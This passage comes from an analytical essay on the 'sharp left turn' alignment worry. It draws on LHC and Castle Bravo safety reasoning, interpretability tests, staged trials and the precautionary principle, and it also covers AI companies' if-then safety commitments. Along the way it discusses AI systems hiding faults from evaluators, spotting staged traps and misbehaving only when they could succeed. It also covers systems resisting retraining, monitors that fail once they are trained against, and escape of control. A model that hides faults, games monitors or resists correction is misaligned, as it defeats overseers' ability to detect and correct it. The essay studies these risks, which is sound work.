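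The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, raised a different worry, that its collisions might produce a tiny black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered mainly by counting similar collisions in nature. The LHC was designed to collide protons carrying 7 trillion electronvolts each. A cosmic ray, a particle from space, produces a collision at least as energetic if it carries 10¹⁷ electronvolts or more and hits a stationary proton. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth had already undergone about a hundred thousand times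 as many as the whole programme would produce.

The review notes that new particles from the LHC would tend to move slowly, while those made by cosmic rays would fly off at high speed. A black hole with no electric charge might therefore pass straight through the Earth if a cosmic ray made it, but stay behind if the LHC did. So the Earth's survival under cosmic rays doesn't rule out every danger from the LHC.

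Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took up this problem in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They studied dead stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, so the difference in speed wouldn't matter. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed those stars long ago. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains why only certain stars count as evidence. Neutron stars are the densest, but their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays below the energy of LHC collisions. White dwarfs have weaker fields, but some of those fields are still too strong, and some white dwarfs aren't dense enough to trap a black hole. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Mangano was also one of the five people who wrote the safety review, so the two conclusions aren't fully independent.

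The objection about speed was the collider's version of the unsampled-mechanism objection, since both hold that the reassuring cases differ from the feared one in a way that matters. Physicists could answer the objection about speed because the difference was specified. They could not have answered an objection that LHC collisions might differ in some unspecified way.

Such arguments are still only as good as their reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the LHC to argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

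P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The chance of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Anyone who argues confidently that alignment will survive a new mechanism, or that it will fail, should also allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

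### The bomb that exceeded its forecast

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, called Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls the usual explanation false. In that explanation, the designers counted on lithium-6 to feed the explosion and treated the more common lithium-7 as almost inert, overlooking a reaction. Lithium-7 also produced fuel in the heat of the explosion. A forecast ruined by an ignored mechanism would resemble the sharp left turn, but the parallel shouldn't carry much weight when the explanation behind it is disputed.

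Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo* that the size of the explosion wasn't a complete surprise either. At the test scientists' request, the designers calculated an upper limit as well as a best estimate and sent both by radio on 18 February. The scientists thought the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, privately allowed for even more and set the safety distances for aircraft accordingly. Kunkle worked at the laboratory that designed the bomb and Ristvet worked for the US military, so their employers had an interest in this account, but they base it on messages sent before the test.

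A cautious upper limit may therefore have saved lives where the best estimate would have failed, but it didn't protect the people of the Marshall Islands. Radioactive fallout reached several inhabited islands and overexposed about 665 residents. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would have been nearly as large. Another bomb in the series, at 7 megatons, sent its cloud to 94,000 feet. The winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast at the heights that mattered most. The scientists had set a sound limit on the size of the explosion, but that limit didn't cover the fallout that caused the harm.

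### Does AI have anything comparable?

Physicists could work out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they could assume the worst possible value for a number they didn't know and still find that it wouldn't. Their theory set firm limits. Two nuclei can't react more often than they meet, and a reaction can't release more energy than the nuclei contain. Alignment research has no theory that limits how far a system's goals can shift while it learns. If researchers assume the worst case, they assume that the system turns against them, which is the possibility they set out to test.

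Limits on what a system can do are easier to find. Developers can test whether a model is able to carry out a step that every plausible route to disaster needs, and if it can't, its goals matter much less. But developers lose this reassurance as models grow more capable, which is when people would most want it.

A natural precedent would require many systems that had learned on their own, gained abilities far beyond their training, and left visible traces if their goals had gone wrong. The nearest case is human evolution, a single disputed example, whereas the LHC argument drew on 3 × 10²² collisions. Earlier changes in how developers build AI add a few more cases, but none involved systems above the ability level at which defenders of the claim expect the turn.

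The collider debate still offers a method. A defender of the sharp left turn claim names the difference between current and future systems that makes today's results unreliable, and researchers look for a case without that difference. If the difference is that current systems gain their abilities through gradient descent, researchers can study a system that gains them another way, even a weak one. If the difference is a level of ability that no existing system has reached, no safe case is available to study.

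### Small trials and evidence from inside the model

Researchers can study the numbers inside a network as well as the model's behaviour, for instance by looking for patterns that appear when the model says something it has represented as false. This could help with the problem METR raised, that a model that has hidden its faults looks the same from outside as one whose faults developers have repaired. In the earlier example, repair was four times as likely as hiding, and more behavioural tests couldn't change that ratio.

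Suppose a tool that inspects the network's internals raises an alarm for 70 per cent of models that are hiding a fault and 10 per cent of those that aren't. If it raises no alarm, the odds that the model has been repaired rather than hiding the fault rise from 4:1 to 12:1 (4 × 0.9 against 1 × 0.3), so the chance that it is hiding something falls from 20 per cent to about 8. Researchers can estimate the tool's reliability by planting faults, as Canale did, and counting how many it finds.

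The 70 per cent figure might be far too high for faults that nobody planted. If developers train a model until the tool stops raising alarms, they may teach it to hide the pattern instead of removing the fault. The biggest weakness is that a tool built for one kind of network may stop working on another. Pope predicted that alignment techniques would survive new advances, but he made an exception for methods like this. A system that learns on its own might also keep much of what it learns in notes and programs that the tool never examines. Evidence from inside the model is therefore probably least reliable just after a change of mechanism, when people need it most.

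A small trial of a specific mechanism can include that mechanism, but not the full range of abilities or opportunities that might come with it. Splitting the sharp left turn into parts, as Kovarik and colleagues suggest for extinction, shows which parts a small trial of autonomous learning could test.

| Part of the claim | What a small trial could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Learning outside gradient descent weakens alignment | Whether alignment falls as the system learns for longer | Whether there is a threshold beyond the longest trial |
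| Developers can't easily repair the damage | Whether retraining restores alignment without removing the new skills | Whether a more capable system would resist retraining |
| Ordinary tests miss the failure | How many planted faults the tests find | How many unplanned faults they find |
| The system misbehaves only when it could succeed | Whether it takes opportunities that researchers have staged | What it does when it knows that an opportunity is real |

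The last part is the hardest to study because it separates "before" from "after". Researchers can leave a fake password where a system will find it and see whether the system uses it. But a system clever enough to be dangerous may also recognise the trap, and making the trap perfectly convincing could require making the opportunity real.

Castle Bravo is a reason to report the results of such trials as upper limits. If a system behaves well in 300 independent trials, the best estimate of its failure rate might be zero, but researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Even this limit is too optimistic if the trials use 300 copies of one system that share a hidden fault, because the trials would not be independent. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, just as the limit on Castle Bravo's yield applied only to the yield.

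A bad result from a small trial would be much more informative than a good one. If alignment fell steadily as a weak system learned on its own, and retraining restored it only by removing the new skills, defenders would have evidence for the mechanism they propose, and critics could no longer call it pure speculation. A good result should still lower a defender's confidence, and by more if the trial was likely to reveal the turn.

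Each larger trial could raise that chance, but would also bring researchers closer to the point where they can't correct a bad result. One way to ease this trade-off is to have a system learn for longer without gaining a wider range of skills. It could spend a year on pure mathematics, with no internet connection and no material on biology, hacking or people. Byrnes himself illustrated autonomous learning with mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper, so he could hardly object that the test left out the mechanism. Yudkowsky has said he is fairly comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis. But if the system stayed aligned, both could still say that mathematics gave it little reason or opportunity to do otherwise.

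## Can a worry that cannot yet be tested justify precaution?

Someone can think a claim too poorly supported to assert but probable enough to insure against. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar difference between science and regulation. Scientists try above all to keep false claims out of scientific knowledge, so they want strong evidence before announcing that a chemical does harm. A regulator who waits for the same evidence may leave people exposed to a poison for years. Toxicologists often take a dose that seemed acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 before treating it as acceptable for people. They act on this figure until they know more, without claiming that people are a hundred times more sensitive.

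Some writers would give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety when forming beliefs. Critics answer that this would distort people's picture of the world and eventually do more harm than good. Precaution against a sharp left turn does not require this unequal weighting. Its supporters can let reassuring results lower their estimate of the probability of a sharp left turn as far as Bayes' rule requires, and then ask whether the remaining probability is high enough to justify acting.

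### How much precaution does a given probability buy?

Let p be the probability that a sharp left turn is coming, which for someone who has seen many good results is the residual probability worked out earlier. Let L be the loss if it comes, r the share of the risk that a measure removes, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Suppose that L is 100 years of world output and that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, so r is 0.1. A measure that costs 0.01 years of output, or about three and a half days' worth, is then worth taking if p exceeds 0.1 per cent. That sum would fund a very large programme of small trials and outside inspection. A measure that costs 2 years of output is worth taking only if p exceeds 20 per cent. A long halt to AI development might cost that much if it kept world output a fifth lower for ten years than it would otherwise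 have been.

The same untested worry can therefore justify cheap measures without justifying costly ones. The residual probabilities in the earlier table ran from 2 to 80 per cent, all far above the 0.1 per cent needed to justify the cheap measure, but only some above the 20 per cent needed to justify the halt. Someone who ends at 9 per cent and someone who ends at 41 should both back the cheap measure, so the dispute over whether good results count as evidence matters only for the halt.

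These figures are invented, and r matters as much as p. The table shows the probability above which a measure is worth taking, with L still at 100.

| Cost in years of world output | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | Never pays | 20% | 4% |

The unsampled-mechanism objection creates a problem for its defenders here. If nobody knows which mechanism will matter, a precaution designed for the known ones may miss it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning does nothing about a system that reasons without writing. A limit on the size of training runs does little about a new algorithm that runs on existing computers, and Yudkowsky and Soares name a breakthrough in algorithms as one way the turn might come. So when less is known about the mechanism, good results lower p by a smaller amount, but r is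 also lower for most measures. The exceptions are measures that work whatever the mechanism is, such as the ability to switch off any large computing centre or a complete halt to AI development, but these tend to be expensive or hard to agree on.

L may also be too high, because people might still contain the system after a turn. If only one turn in four ended in catastrophe, the average loss would be 25 years, and the two thresholds would rise to 0.4 and 80 per cent.

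### The precautionary principle

An expected-value calculation needs a figure for p. The precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy, is meant for cases where nobody has a reliable one. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures even where the science is incomplete, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

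*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to AI. It concedes that scientists have reached no consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but argues that states have a duty to regulate it, partly because of the right to life in international human rights law. Its main reason is that conclusive evidence may come too late, the same problem that makes the sharp left turn hard to study. This argument supports taking some action but doesn't settle how much, which is the subject of most philosophical work on the principle.

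Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition states how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy states what to do. For the sharp left turn, one version would be "If a new mechanism might break the alignment of highly capable systems, developers must not use it." The harm is broken alignment, the knowledge condition is "might", and the remedy is a ban.

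Manson uses the name "catastrophe principle" for the version of the precautionary principle in which the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is mere possibility, and he thinks it fails. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring an eternal loss. But it is also possible that God punishes people for believing out of caution, and that the precaution leads to a catastrophe of its own. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the knowledge condition is raised so that a threat counts only once there is good scientific evidence for it, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for. The claim that "some future mechanism" will break alignment meets the standard of mere possibility, as does every other conceivable threat, but it does not meet a standard that requires evidence from existing systems.

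The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal is more careful. It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually too timid. It prefers an option that pays 7 or 6 to one that pays 15 or 5, even if the 15 is nearly certain. Gardiner, following the political philosopher John Rawls, would use it only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
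2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The first condition clearly holds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from effectively zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The third condition holds if a sharp left turn would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control. Whether the second holds depends on the precaution. Funding alignment trials would require people to give up little that they care about, while a long halt would mean giving up medicines and wealth that many of them care about a great deal.

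It is hardest to judge whether the threat is realistic. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a similar version of the principle, wants scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based on criteria including coherence, analogy, precedent and precision. Soares's account of why goals might not follow capabilities is coherent. The analogy with evolution is weaker than its defenders believe. There are partial precedents, such as the agents that pooled their abilities to attack Hugging Face, but none is close to a sharp left turn. The claim is imprecise when it refers only to "some future mechanism" and much more precise when it specifies autonomous learning, as Byrnes does. The version that specifies autonomous learning therefore seems realistic enough to count, and the version that specifies no mechanism is credible mostly because of it.

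Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives a rough idea of professional opinion. It found that 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, because a danger can be exaggerated and still justify precautions. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, so it isn't a fringe view that the decisive gains will come from somewhere else. But only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the survey predates the long-running agents of 2026.

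*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures what careful people do, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit their intuitions better. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the rule covers only easy cases. He reads Gardiner's conditions as including that the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, and hardly anyone would refuse such a precaution. No measure against a sharp left turn is sure to work, since states can break a treaty and a misaligned system can pass a test.

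### Steel's proportionality

A common way to repair the precautionary principle is to set a minimum standard of evidence that a threat must meet. Steel shows that this isn't enough, because the precaution may have harmful side effects that meet the same standard, and the principle would then recommend both taking the precaution and avoiding it. He wants the aggressiveness of a precaution to match the plausibility and severity of the threat, and he divides this proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires people to choose the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

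A precautionary rule might ban any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing an irreversible catastrophe. This rule would support a ban on autonomous learning. But if states could enforce that ban only by threatening to destroy each other's computing centres, it could plausibly start a nuclear war, so the same rule would forbid it. This version therefore fails the consistency requirement. A milder version might require developers to show that alignment has held at each stage before they let a system learn for longer. This version can pass because it is unlikely to start a war, though a defender would have to check whether it lets less careful rivals take the lead.

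Steel's approach doesn't automatically favour the mild measure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he begins by choosing a safety target, and a measure that can't reach that target doesn't qualify, however mild it is. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that staged testing would miss a fault that appears only when a takeover could succeed. The disagreement is again about r, the share of the risk that a measure would remove.

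Other critics have tried to prove that precautionary rules break down. The philosopher Martin Peterson found certain versions of the precautionary principle inconsistent with other standards of good decision-making. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends his results to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or values can't be compared, which the principle's supporters had thought safe from his argument. These proofs concern principles stated as formal rules of choice, so they don't seem to refute the weaker idea in the Rio Declaration, that uncertainty alone doesn't justify delay.

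### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky gave the name Pascal's mugging to the best-known problem with acting on small probabilities of enormous losses. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use magical powers to save a vast number of lives. You are almost certain he's lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of lives large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

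The same could happen with precaution against AI. If L includes every future generation, it might be a billion years of output instead of 100. The measure that costs 2 years of output would then be worth taking if p exceeded one in 50 million, and there is almost no story about AI for which anyone could confidently put p below that. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* finds a related fault in versions that give avoiding catastrophe priority without any proviso. Under such a rule, the slightest increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. The paper argues that versions with provisos break other conditions that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

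The sharp left turn resembles Pascal's mugging only if its probability is tiny, and many people in this debate think it is higher. At Alex Turner's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent, a loss of 100 years of output is enough to justify a good deal of caution, even without counting the far future. The comparison becomes fair when a defender who can't support a value for the probability p responds by raising the loss L, because the mugger also gets the wallet by raising the stakes.

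*A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, by Stephen Haller, deliberately parallels Pascal's wager. Haller argues that when uncertain scientific models predict global catastrophe, self-interest is a reason for precaution even for people whom the models don't convince. Insurance works in roughly the same way. But to avoid Pascal's mugging, Haller's reader still needs some reason to take the models more seriously than a stranger's promise.

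### Opposite worries

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle applies to halting AI development. A halt might prevent a sharp left turn, but it might also cause a disaster. It could delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, leave development to a secret military project, or let computing power pile up so that AI advances much faster when the halt ends. The table gives the outcomes in years of world output, assuming for simplicity that a halt works perfectly in the first case.

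| | A turn is coming and a halt prevents it | No turn is coming | No turn is coming, but a halt causes an equal catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −2 | −2 | −102 |
| Carry on | −100 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first two columns, maximin favours the halt, because its worst outcome is −2, against −100 for carrying on. The third column reverses the choice by lowering the worst outcome of halting to −102. Minimax regret, a rival rule, measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each column and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. It also switches from halting to carrying on, because the largest regret from halting rises from 2 to 102, while the largest from carrying on stays at 98. Neither rule uses probabilities, so a single far-fetched column can reverse the choice. Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to exclude such columns, and it has to apply as strictly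 to stories about the dangers of halting as to stories about AI.

When we use probabilities, the opposite worries have a less dramatic effect, but they still matter. Suppose p is 0.3, and a halt that removes a tenth of the risk saves 3 years of output on average and costs 2. If the halt also raises the chance of another equal catastrophe by one percentage point, it loses 1 more year on average, which cancels the gain. A programme of trials and inspections that removed as much risk but cost only 0.01 years would still be worthwhile if it raised that chance by almost three points.

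Two opposite worries cancel out only if they are equally probable, and people need reasons to think that they are. If a defender of precaution says only that an unknown mechanism might break alignment, an optimist can reply that an unknown mechanism might make alignment easy, and that a halt would delay its discovery. Neither has given a reason to favor halting or continuing. Soares argues that AI systems are naturally drawn toward accurate thinking but not toward good goals, which would be a reason for precaution if he is right. The case for precaution has to rest on that argument, because the lack of evidence is the same for both sides.

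Some critics think the worry itself is harmful because it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find this distraction argument poorly supported. For example, they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and think the release of ChatGPT explains both the talk and the boom. Still, attention and money are limited, so anyone weighing a precaution should consider what else the same people could have done.

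### Can anyone trust the probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a probability needs a sound basis to be useful. Insurers can count past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory, but an AI catastrophe has no past cases and no such theory. Estimates of its probability therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and nobody can check how good forecasters are at predicting rare events without precedent. They think governments shouldn't restrict AI on the basis of such guesses, and should prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

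They're right that nobody can defend 12 per cent against 8, but choosing a policy doesn't always require that much precision. If p could reasonably be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, the cheap measure in the example is worthwhile across that whole range, which is close to their own advice. The halt is worthwhile only if p is above 20 per cent, and the evidence can't settle whether it is, which limits what a defender of the halt can claim.

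Even the risks that companies have studied most closely have this problem. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express AI companies' safety limits as expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by their chance of success and the damage each would do. For cyber attacks, they started from an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but had to supply most of the other figures themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number. They didn't use the method for AI systems that automate AI research, the mechanism closest to the sharp left turn, because such automation isn't tied to one path to harm.

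### The safety argument may be the mistaken one

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about calculated risks, which came up earlier with the particle collider, applies to anyone who thinks p is too small to bother with. Suppose an optimist has an argument that puts p at 0.01 per cent, a tenth of what the cheap measure requires. The optimist is 95 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and would put p at 10 per cent if it weren't. Then

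p = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

The overall probability is about 0.5 per cent, which is fifty times the original figure and five times the probability needed to justify the cheap measure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To justify not paying for the cheap measure, the optimist would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of an argument about systems that nobody has built.

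The same reasoning lowers a pessimist's estimate. Someone whose argument implies that p is 95 per cent, and who would say 5 per cent if the argument failed, should settle on a figure well below 95. But they would still have reason to favour a halt that loses 2 years of output if they thought the argument had more than a 1 in 6 chance of being sound, because their overall probability would then exceed 20 per cent. The case for such a halt can therefore survive serious doubts about Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, provided that the halt would remove a tenth of the risk without creating comparable risks of its own.

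People could try to examine how sound such arguments are before they decide. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a system and the case for its safety well enough to act. The researchers tried it on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that people can connect an argument to direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have only structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high. They add that it may be useful to learn that people can't understand a highly advanced AI, and a decision-maker could treat that as a reason to wait.

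### What people propose

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They think catastrophe is the likely result if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods, so they aren't appealing to a small probability of a large loss. Their p is close to 1, and the cost of a halt hardly affects their conclusion. With a p of 0.9 and a halt that removes half the risk, the benefit in the example is 45 years of output. Someone who accepts those figures should support a halt that costs far more than 2 years of output. The weak part of their case is their confidence, which rests on a theory with few confirmed predictions.

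At the other end, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), dismisses the fear that AI will kill everyone as unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that they were entering a danger zone. These are good questions, and much of the debate about the sharp left turn is an attempt to answer them. But failing to answer them shows only that people shouldn't assert the claim with confidence, not that p is zero. Andreessen's own forecast, that an AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, can't be tested yet either. Both sides also have a stake in their views, since Andreessen invests in AI companies and Yudkowsky and Soares have given their careers to the opposite view.

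Most positions lie between these. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, calls the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and thinks it distracts from more important problems. LeCun expects new technology to bring countermeasures, as it has in the past. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence for ever is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In Popper's terms, his claim is a prohibition, because it says that something cannot happen.

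Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made about AI. LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed that human extinction is unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but differed over how fast capability will grow and whether people can recover from failures. In this report's terms, they agree about L and disagree about p and r. On existential risk in general, the two sides also differed mainly over forecasts and causes. This is mildly encouraging, since evidence can in principle change a forecast, but whether people can recover from failures is also the most dangerous question to test.

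### Commitments that wait for a mechanism

A government or company could decline to halt now but commit itself to halting if a system capable of autonomous learning appears. Suppose p is 15 per cent and the turn can come only through autonomous learning, which has an even chance of ever arriving. Halting today would save 1.5 years of output on average but give up 2. If autonomous learning arrives, the probability of a turn rises to 30 per cent and halting would save 3 years on average, so it becomes worthwhile, even if nobody has learned anything new about alignment in the meantime.

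Waiting for a signal works only if there is still time to act once it appears. If waiting halves the share of the risk that a halt removes, the halt again saves 1.5 years and is no longer worthwhile. The sharper someone expects the turn to be, the less they should trust a plan that waits for a signal. The plan also works only for people who name a mechanism. Someone who fears "some future mechanism" can't say what the signal would be, so they have to choose between acting now and never acting.

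AI companies already make promises of this form, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For instance, a developer may promise to add security measures, limits on use and live monitoring if a model can give novices meaningful help with making weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed one of their thresholds.

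A commitment like this is worth little unless it specifies what happens next. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks, has separate categories for promises about which test result counts as crossing a threshold and promises about what the company must then do. The study counts a sentence as a commitment even if its verb is "may", "could" or "consider", so a company can make many commitments that oblige it to do very little. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions. The same assessment gave no company more than 50 per cent for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, and gave 8 of the 12 companies 25 per cent or less.

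Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic once put off deciding what level of hacking ability should trigger safeguards, and that its new policy, published in February 2026, leaves out that category. By their account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered safeguards under OpenAI's rules that April, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview triggered no protocol under Anthropic's. When companies use different triggers, outsiders can't tell whether a model that triggers no safeguards is safer or its maker's rules are looser.

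The threshold for automated AI research comes closest to a trigger for a sharp left turn, because defenders of the claim have named that mechanism. One such threshold was reached in 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. Anterola and his co-authors propose a common version for all companies, which would measure AI progress, establish the normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. Unlike a list of mechanisms, this trigger would respond to a sudden jump even if nobody had foreseen the cause. But a jump large enough to notice may already have produced a system that people can't correct, and a new mechanism that raised ability at the usual pace wouldn't set off the trigger at all. Reinforcement learning on long tasks changed how models gain ability, and a developer watching only for a break in the trend could have missed that change.

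A trigger based on the mechanism would fill the second gap. It might apply to any system that goes on learning for more than a month without people choosing its tasks, whatever its test scores. The developer could then extend the learning only in stages, and would have to measure the system's alignment at each one, with planted faults to check the measurements. The economist Alan Randall thinks a good precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, and a staged trial would do both. Companies that may proceed until someone proves danger have a reason not to look for it. Placing the burden of proof on them, as the Wingspread statement does, would give them a reason to pay for the tests, because they would have to show that alignment held at one stage before moving to the next.

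Such a rule imposes little burden while no system meets its description, so people who put p at 2 per cent and people who put it at 40 can both accept it. They would still have to agree on who checks compliance. The companies wrote their current frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, and each has a reason to loosen its own if a competitor does. Anterola and his co-authors therefore want minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, and enforcement if governments create a body with the power to do it.
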